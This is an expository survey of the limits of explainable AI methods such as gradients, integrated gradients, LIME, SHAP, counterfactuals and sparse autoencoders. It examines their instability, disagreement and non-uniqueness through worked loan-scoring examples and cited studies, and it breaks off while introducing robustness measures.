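# Limits of explainable AI: stability, robustness, comprehensibility and the missing definition of an explanation

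## How explanation methods assign importance to inputs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making a machine-learning model, or its outputs, understandable to people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) points out that those people may be developers, regulators or ordinary users, and that they do not all need the same thing. For example, a bank's engineer may want to know why a credit model makes odd mistakes, while an applicant the bank turned down wants to know the reason and what to do about it.

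Explanation methods are needed because models now in use, such as neural networks, are hard to understand from their weights. A linear model with ten inputs is a list of ten weights, and anyone who has the list can work out how an output came about. A neural network is a long chain of simple functions with weights set by training, and a single weight means very little on its own. This is true even of tiny networks, such as the one that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained to predict law students' grades in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each and 941 weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler model to explain it.

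The stand-in's purpose depends partly on how good the model is. Saarela and Geogieva (2022), in *Robustness, Stability, and Fidelity of Explanations*, list three cases from earlier work on image models. If the model does worse than a human expert, explanations help developers find the fault. If the two perform about equally well, explanations can persuade users that the model deserves some confidence. If the model does better, the expert might learn something from it.

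A local explanation covers one output, such as the score of one loan applicant, while a global explanation covers the whole model. Some models, such as linear models and small decision trees, are readable by design. For the others, researchers compute an explanation after training, called a post-hoc explanation. The gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are all local, post-hoc methods. All except counterfactuals produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output.

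### The gradient

The oldest and cheapest of these attributions is the derivative of the output with respect to each input:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $x_i$ is one of its features. A large $g_i$ means that a tiny change in feature $i$ would move the output a lot. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed gradients of class probabilities as local explanations, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

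Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear score, $S(I) = w^{T}I + b$, where $I$ is the image as a list of pixel values. The size of each weight in $w$ is then the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a particular image $I_0$ it can be approximated by a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) whose weights are the gradient of $S$ at $I_0$. They take the absolute value of the gradient for each pixel, keep the largest across the colour channels, and display the result as a saliency map. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network.

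The gradient can miss an input that matters, because the function can be flat at that input's current value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the network's only input is assigned no importance, even though raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

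### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to look at the whole route to the input and not just at its end. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input against which the method counts contributions: a black image, say, or all zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each feature travelled:

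$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, the full change in the output.

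Integrated gradients always satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's output at the input $x$ and at the baseline $x'$. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough. The user chooses the baseline. They advise choosing one where the model's score is close to zero, so that the attributions can be read as dividing up the output itself.

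They also argued that integrated gradients is special among methods of this sort because the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give four sets of conditions under which integrated gradients is the unique method within a class.

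### LIME

Both gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, only needs to be able to run it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, in the neighbourhood of a single input. For text or images the procedure goes like this:

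1. Rewrite the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise and that can be on or off, such as the words of an email or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies by switching off random subsets of the parts. In a photograph, a patch that is off turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
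5. Fit a linear model to these weighted results, with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. The coefficients are the explanation.

As a formula, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of on and off parts, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, with $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ a width that the user sets. A small $\sigma$ makes the fit very local.

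Ribeiro and colleagues showed that LIME can reveal a flaw that a classifier's accuracy does not. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out text. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

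They also acknowledged that the method can fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no combination of patches can explain that label, because the tone is in all of them. A straight line also fits badly where the model curves sharply near the input.

### Shapley values and SHAP

A different tradition starts from economics. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Line the players up in a random order, let them join one at a time, and note how much the total rises when each one joins. A player's share is the average of that rise over all possible orders. For player $i$ in a group $N$ of $n$ players,

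$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is what the subset $S$ achieves by itself. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

To explain a model, we treat the features as the players and the output as the proceeds. $v(S)$ must then give the output when only the features in $S$ are known, but most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $S$. When no features are known, this is the average prediction. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

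The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so 30 features already give more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, gets the values from a regression much like LIME's. They proved that LIME's linear fit returns Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty and gives a copy that keeps $s$ of $M$ parts the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

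This weight is infinite when $s$ is 0 or $M$, so the surrogate must match the model exactly when every part is off and when every part is on.

Much of SHAP's appeal comes from a theorem that only one attribution satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that the theorem applies only once the value function $v$ has been chosen, and that different choices give very different results. With conditional expectations, a feature the model never uses can receive a non-zero score because it is correlated with one the model does use. In one example, the model is $f = y^2$, which does not depend on the second feature, $x$, yet $x$ and $y$ each receive 11.25 of a total of 22.5. They also fitted a linear model to real data on diabetes progression. The model used only three of the ten features, and the conditional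 method gave the other seven non-zero scores.

Their alternative fills in missing features from a baseline, so that $v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})$. A feature that the model ignores then always gets zero importance. The baseline can also be chosen to suit the purpose of the explanation. For a refused loan applicant, a baseline with the applicant's own age would assign all the importance to things the applicant can change. However, someone has to choose the baseline, and readers have to keep it in mind. Both versions remain in use. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) treats the conditional and baseline forms, among others, as separate computational problems. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard, although the distribution it relies on is typically unknown.

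### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues use counterfactual explanations instead of scores. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In their example, an applicant learns that the bank refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing how the model works.

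To find such a statement, fix the desired output $y'$ and search for an input $x^{*}$ that produces it while staying as close as possible to the real input $x$:

$$\arg\min_{x^{*}}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x^{*}) - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x^{*}), \qquad d(x,x^{*}) = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x^{*}_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The search starts from a random point and gradually raises $\lambda$, which gives more weight to reaching the target. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how much that feature varies in the data. Dividing by it gives less weight to changes in features that vary widely. Minimizing the sum of absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged, so the resulting sentence stays short. Different starting points may lead to different counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues think it often helps to offer more than one.

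The counterfactuals depend heavily on the choice of distance. In the law-school network, the inputs were undergraduate grades, an entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced counterfactuals in which race was 0.3 or −1.0. After Wachter and colleagues switched to the distance above and forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's explanation was that an exam score of 34.0 would have led to an average predicted grade. For the two black students in the sample, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

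### Explanations by learned concepts

Importance scores on raw inputs can leave unclear what about the input was important. Longo and colleagues imagine a heatmap that highlights the teeth in a portrait labelled "young adult"; the viewer still cannot tell whether the whiteness or the smile mattered. Concept methods try to identify such properties. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV, which lets a user define a concept after training by supplying examples, then tests how much that concept matters to the model's predictions. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. They don't need a predefined list of concepts. Instead, researchers interpret a feature from the inputs that activate it most, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*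 (2026) describes. How well this works is unsettled. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to reach an overall conclusion.

### One loan score, several answers

Suppose a lender gives each applicant one rating for income and another for repayment history, and uses the lower rating as the loan score: $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$. An applicant with ratings of 0.51 and 0.50 gets a score of 0.50. Explanation methods disagree about how important each rating is to this score, even though the model is fully known.

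The gradient is (0, 1) because the second rating is the lower one. A small change in the second rating moves the score by the same amount, while a small change in the first has no effect. The gradient measures how the score responds to small changes around this input.

With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients follows the straight line through the points $(0.51\alpha,\ 0.50\alpha)$. The second rating is lower at every point after the start, so the gradient there is (0, 1), and the attributions are $0.51 \times 0 = 0$ and $0.50 \times 1 = 0.50$. They measure how much each rating contributes to the rise in the score when both grow from zero in fixed proportion.

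Shapley values with the same baseline switch the ratings on one at a time:

| Order | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | min(0.51, 0) − min(0, 0) = 0 | min(0.51, 0.50) − min(0.51, 0) = 0.50 |
| $x_2$ first | min(0.51, 0.50) − min(0, 0.50) = 0.50 | min(0, 0.50) − min(0, 0) = 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An input's Shapley value is the amount it adds to a model's score, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the score depends on two ratings, and neither can raise it alone. Whichever rating is added second gets credit for the whole increase. Each rating comes second in half of the orders, so they share the credit equally.

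LIME's answer depends on how it weights the combinations of ratings. If "off" means a rating of zero, the score is 0.50 when both ratings are on and 0 otherwise. A linear fit that weights all four combinations equally gives each rating a coefficient of 0.25 and has an intercept of −0.125, so it predicts 0.375 for the real applicant instead of 0.50. As the weighting concentrates on combinations closer to the applicant's, both coefficients approach 0.50. Kernel SHAP's weights force the intercept to be 0 and the coefficients to sum to 0.50, which restores the Shapley answer of 0.25 each.

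A counterfactual depends on the target score. If the lender's approval threshold is 0.51, the applicant only has to raise the second rating by 0.01. If the threshold is 0.60, both ratings have to rise, the first by 0.09 and the second by 0.10, even though the gradient gave the first rating no importance.

All of these results are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues worked through the same minimum function at the input (1, 3), where integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the lower value and the Shapley method attributes half to each, and they called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The methods also disagree on the cube of $x_1 + x_2$. At (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi get 180 and 36 from integrated gradients but 170 and 46 from baseline Shapley values. A user who sees only a list of scores, without the question it was computed to answer, can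 easily mistake it for the answer to a different question.

### Stability, robustness, fidelity and comprehensibility

Disagreement between methods is therefore weak evidence against any of them, and researchers judge each method on other qualities. Stability means getting the same explanation when the same method runs again on the same input and model. LIME may lack it because it draws random samples. Robustness means that the explanation changes little when the input changes little and the prediction stays the same. The loan applicant with two nearly equal ratings is a hard case. Fidelity, often called faithfulness, is agreement between the explanation and what the model does. Comprehensibility is how well a given person can understand the explanation and use it correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues note that it varies with the audience, since a specialist may be able to read a small probabilistic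 network where a layperson would rather have a few weighted features.

Papers often swap the terms stability and robustness. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) uses "robustness" for insensitivity to small input changes, but many other papers call that property stability. A claim that a method is "stable" therefore means little without checking whether the test reran the method on the same input or changed the input.

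## Whether the same prediction gets the same explanation twice

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank computes the explanation again the next day. The explanation may differ even though the applicant's data and the prediction have not changed, and the difference is not always an error. The program may have drawn different random numbers, or someone may have changed a setting, switched to another method or retrained the model overnight.

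### The random seed

LIME fits a linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, so changing the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random draws) produces new copies and a slightly different fit. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two measures of this variation. According to *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), one measures whether the runs select the same features and the other whether they give those features the same weights.

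*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) used LIME to explain the same prediction 100 times, for one randomly chosen case in breast cancer data. The prediction came from a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees (here 500). Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the case and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed from run to run. Saarela and Geogieva recorded a worse result on skin images, where LIME's stability was 0%.

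LIME usually selects features with LASSO, a kind of regression that adds them one at a time. At each step it adds the feature that correlates best with whatever the fit has not yet accounted for. If two candidates are nearly level, chance decides which one enters, and that choice affects the later steps. Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to check at each step whether the leading candidate would probably win again on fresh copies. It passes if

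$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the estimated correlations of the two leading candidates, $n$ is the number of copies, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance that a single copy contributes to the difference. $Z_\alpha$ is about 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the candidate fails, the algorithm generates more copies and starts again.

The formula can require many copies. With $\hat\sigma = 0.3$ and a gap of 0.01 between the candidates, LIME needs about 4,900. Halving the gap quadruples that number. If the two features matter exactly equally, no number of copies is enough, and Zhou and colleagues suggest a cap for such cases.

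SHAP has two places where chance can enter. Kernel SHAP runs the model on only some of the subsets of features when there are too many to try them all. It also has to fill in the "missing" features, and it usually does so with values from a sample of the training data, called the background. The loan score from the previous section, which is the lower of an applicant's two ratings, shows what the background does. The applicant has ratings of 0.51 and 0.50. Suppose that half of the lender's past applicants had ratings of 0.40 and 0.30, and the other half 0.30 and 0.40. The Shapley values depend on which past applicant supplies the missing values:

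| Background applicant | Credit to first rating | Credit to second rating |
|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| (0.30, 0.40) | 0.15 | 0.05 |

SHAP averages over the background data, so each rating gets 0.10 when all past applicants are included. But a random sample of 100 will rarely contain exactly 50 of each kind of applicant. If 53 of them have ratings of (0.30, 0.40), the scores are 0.103 and 0.097, and the first rating ranks higher. If only 47 do, the order reverses. The scores barely change, but an applicant who reads only the top of the list gets the opposite answer. A larger sample would bring both scores closer to 0.10, but their order would still depend on which applicants were sampled.

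Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this happens on real data. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model. For each test case they kept the trained model fixed, ran SHAP with five different seeds, and compared all ten pairs of runs. Each run used 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's official tutorials. The table gives their results for one of the models, a neural network for tabular data called FT-Transformer, with Kernel SHAP and randomly drawn backgrounds:

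| Dataset | Test cases | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs of runs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

On a fourth dataset, which concerns income, the top three features changed in 24% of pairs. For Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature changed at least once across the five runs for 67.7% of applicants. That dataset has only ten features, so the budget of 1,024 covers every possible subset, and the choice of background rows is the likely cause of the changes.

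The same runs look stable by a different measure. Hwang and colleagues also computed the ordinary distance between the lists of scores and compared it with the distance expected if a fixed amount of importance were spread at random. Almost none of the pairs were farther apart than that. As in the loan example, many features have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change reorders them. I expect most users to care about the order, and a test that reports only distances won't detect the reordering.

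For one refused applicant in the German Credit data, the model put the probability of bad credit risk at 94%, but the explanation changed greatly between runs. One run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Over five runs, existing credit lines ranked anywhere from second to eleventh, and none of the 16 features made the top three in at least four runs. This is an extreme case, since three features met that threshold for the median applicant in the dataset. But Hwang and colleagues also found other confident predictions with very unstable explanations.

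### Settings the user chooses

The size of the background is one such setting. With 1,600 background rows instead of 100, the share of run pairs with different top three features on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows brought it to about zero. On German Credit with a neural network, 9–13% of pairs still differed with the full training data, because Kernel SHAP tried at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets of the 16 features. Larger backgrounds also take longer to run. With only 100 rows, a single run over the Give Me Some Credit test cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

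One way to get consistent results with less computation is to replace the random rows with cluster centres, which summarise the training data. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs, but the explanations were often far from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows. The cluster centres are a different background, so SHAP computes a different quantity.

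Integrated gradients involves no random sampling, but the user still has to choose a baseline. For the loan applicant, with a baseline of (0, 0), the method attributes 0 to the first rating and 0.50 to the second. With a baseline of (0.30, 0.40), it attributes 0.19 to the first and 0.01 to the second, because the first rating is now the lower one for 91% of the path from the baseline to the applicant's ratings. With (0.40, 0.30), the attributions are 0 and 0.20. A lender could therefore present either rating as the main reason for the score without changing the model or the method.

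In LIME, the width of the neighbourhood has a similar effect. The output of the one-variable network from the previous section rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, a straight line fitted to points spread evenly between 1 and 3 has a slope of 0. If the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the slope is about 0.16. The narrow fit describes small changes around the input, while the wide fit also includes the region where the output is still rising.

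### The choice of method

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on one prediction and need a way to measure how much the results differ. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

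Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(A)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement only if it has the same sign. Signed rank agreement requires both. Here are two invented explanations of a refusal, where a positive score pushes towards refusing:

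| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | debt, +0.40 | debt, +0.22 |
| 2 | income, −0.30 | income, +0.15 |
| 3 | late payments, +0.20 | savings, −0.10 |
| 4 | savings, −0.10 | age, +0.05 |

Debt, income and savings are in both lists, so feature agreement is 3/4. Debt and income also keep their positions, so rank agreement is 2/4. Debt and savings keep their signs, so sign agreement is also 2/4. Only debt keeps both its position and its sign, so signed rank agreement is 1/4. Two other measures compare the order of any set of features the user cares about, such as whether income ranks above debt.

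These figures need a comparison with chance. Krishna and colleagues used the top five features on COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset with seven features. Two random rankings of seven features share, on average, 5/7 (71%) of their top five, so high feature agreement on COMPAS is weak evidence that two explanations match. The stricter measures are more informative.

Their experiments compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and gradient times input. The sampling methods used enough samples for their results to stabilize, or far more than earlier work recommended, so random noise should explain little of the disagreement. On COMPAS, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple cases, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other.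 On news text, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

The pattern of agreement fits what the methods compute. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity to small changes in the input, while integrated gradients and gradient times input measure something closer to each feature's contribution to the prediction. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both worked with the same patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

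People seem to have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Of the data scientists interviewed, 84% had often run into such conflicts. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

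*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable amount of agreement. This may be useful to a team that can choose its model, but it doesn't help explain a model already in use. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong about what the model does.

### Equally accurate models

Retraining a model can change the explanation even when the explanation method is exact. In a lender's data, for example, every applicant might pay 20% of their income in tax. One model could approve anyone with an income above £45,000, and another could approve anyone who pays more than £9,000 in tax. They would make identical decisions on this data, but a correct attribution would give all the importance to income for the first model and to tax for the second.

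The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss $L$, its average error, is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L^{*} + \epsilon\}$$

*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that Breiman had already pointed to the varying importance scores of input features. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) treats such differences as a reason to ask how faithful explanations are. But the differences do not prove a fault, since in the tax example each explanation is faithful to its own model.

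In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested which source of randomness in training affects explanations most. They trained pools of 100 neural networks on each of five datasets. Each pool varied only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, only dropout (the random pattern of units switched off during training), or all three. For pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy that predicted the same class for an input, they measured how many top features the explanations shared.

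On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap between explanations. The differences between sources of randomness were smaller on images, but Apicella and colleagues also used another type of network there, so they cannot say whether the data or the network was responsible. Gradients and integrated gradients showed similar patterns. Neither method draws random samples, so the variation came from the models. A large Rashomon set did not always mean more disagreement. On the tabular data, varying the data order or dropout often produced more near-best models, but their explanations were more alike.

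Hwang and colleagues compared how much an explanation changes when the model is retrained and when SHAP is rerun. Retraining generally changed it more on German Credit and Diabetes, which have fewer than 1,000 rows each, while rerunning SHAP changed it more on the two datasets with about 45,000 rows. A team with little data may therefore gain less from a better SHAP estimate than it hopes. Terminology also varies. Hwang and colleagues use "explanation multiplicity" for variation within one method and distinguish it from variation across models, while *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) lists it as a form of model multiplicity.

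### Learned features and circuits

Newer methods analyze the inside of the network instead of scoring its inputs. Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features in a language model's activations, are a good test of whether such methods find a single set of true parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of them on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed for the starting weights.

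The features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other. Each feature has one set of weights for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activations. They counted a feature as shared if both sets matched those of the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction). For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared.

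Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger autoencoders reduced it. Autoencoders of an older design also overlapped more, and earlier work with smaller ones of that design had found over 90% of features shared. The amount of variation depends heavily on the design, but a list of features from one training run does not cover everything the model uses.

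Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a network carries out and where each step happens. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

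The network was small enough to check every circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose values behaved like the algorithm's steps when changed. Both algorithms fit perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

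The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, so models with many things to learn may be more constrained. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. All of these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model to check whether it has the same problem.

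### What the remedies achieve

More samples reduce the noise in LIME and SHAP but require more computation, and they can't separate tied features. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a version of LIME that uses nearby training examples instead of random copies. This version gives the same result every time, but it may approximate the model badly where training examples are scarce.

Fixing the seed is the easiest remedy but the least informative. In the loan example, a seed that draws 53 applicants with ratings of (0.30, 0.40) will put the first rating on top every time. The bank, the applicant and the auditor can all reproduce the list, but none will learn that another seed reverses it. Paulo and Belrose give the real example of a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, which used one seed throughout. They think another team's success in matching features across layers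 probably depended on this.

Recording the seed is still useful because it lets others repeat a calculation exactly. Apicella and colleagues advise recording separate seeds for the starting weights, data order and dropout. But researchers have to change the seed to find out how much an explanation varies.

Averaging an explanation over 25 independent runs reduces the noise, leaving a fifth of the spread of a single run. Averaging over several models, however, may produce an explanation that describes none of them. For gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed background, the average of the models' scores is exactly the score of a model that averages their outputs. The averaged explanation therefore fits if the bank uses that combined model, but it can hide the reason for the decision if the bank uses only one of the models.

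Reporting the variation seems the most honest option. Hwang and colleagues suggest giving each feature's median score, its range of scores and ranks, and how often it reached the top three. For the German Credit applicant, such a report would show that no ranking deserved much trust. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP attach uncertainty estimates to the scores. *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2024) argues that such estimates cover only the error in fitting the explanation. Its method adds uncertainty where the boundary between the model's classes is complicated, because similar inputs near such a boundary can get different explanations.

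None of these figures includes the variation that comes from the choice of baseline or method, so a narrow range can make an explanation look more stable than it is. A consistent explanation can also be misleading, because a developer can build a model so that its explanations hide a feature it uses.

### When two explanations can both be right

For a fixed model, input and full background dataset, there is only one correct set of Shapley values. If two SHAP runs estimate these values and produce different scores, at least one contains error. Two features with equal Shapley values should be reported as tied, and any difference in their ranking is due to sampling error.

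Two explanations that use different baselines or methods can both be right, because they describe different things. Only the loan applicant's second rating matters for a tiny change in the score, but the first matters most in a comparison with someone rated (0.30, 0.40). Explanations of two different models can also both be right about their own models. It is a mistake to read either one as a fact about the world, for example that income and not tax decides who repays.

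Circuits are harder to judge. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, yet describe different computations or put the same computation in different places. One response is to accept both explanations if they predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results.

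That response works for someone who only needs predictions, but not for someone who wants to know which route the network takes. A circuit that computes XOR by itself is sufficient for the task, but the full network may still rely on other parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also require a causal reason for excluding each of those parts.

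## How explanations respond to small changes in the input

Suppose the bank corrects a rounding error in an applicant's income and runs the model again. The probability of default barely changes, but the explanation now lists a different reason first. If the bank used LIME, the difference may come from its random sampling. If it used the gradient, which is always the same for the same input, the correction itself must have changed the explanation.

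An explanation is not robust if it changes a lot when the input changes slightly. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two reasons for wanting robustness. First, an explanation meant to hold for inputs close to a given one should stay roughly the same across them. Second, users may want to apply the explanation to similar cases, which only works if it still fits them.

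### Measuring robustness

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and look for the nearby input that makes this ratio largest:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores that explains input $x$, and $\epsilon$ is how far from $x$ the search may go. The result is called a local Lipschitz estimate, after the mathematical term for a limit on how fast a function can change. It is an estimate because the search may miss the worst input. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, the search covers only real examples within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Saarela and Geogieva later used a Lipschitz measure on explanations of a skin cancer classifier.

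Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

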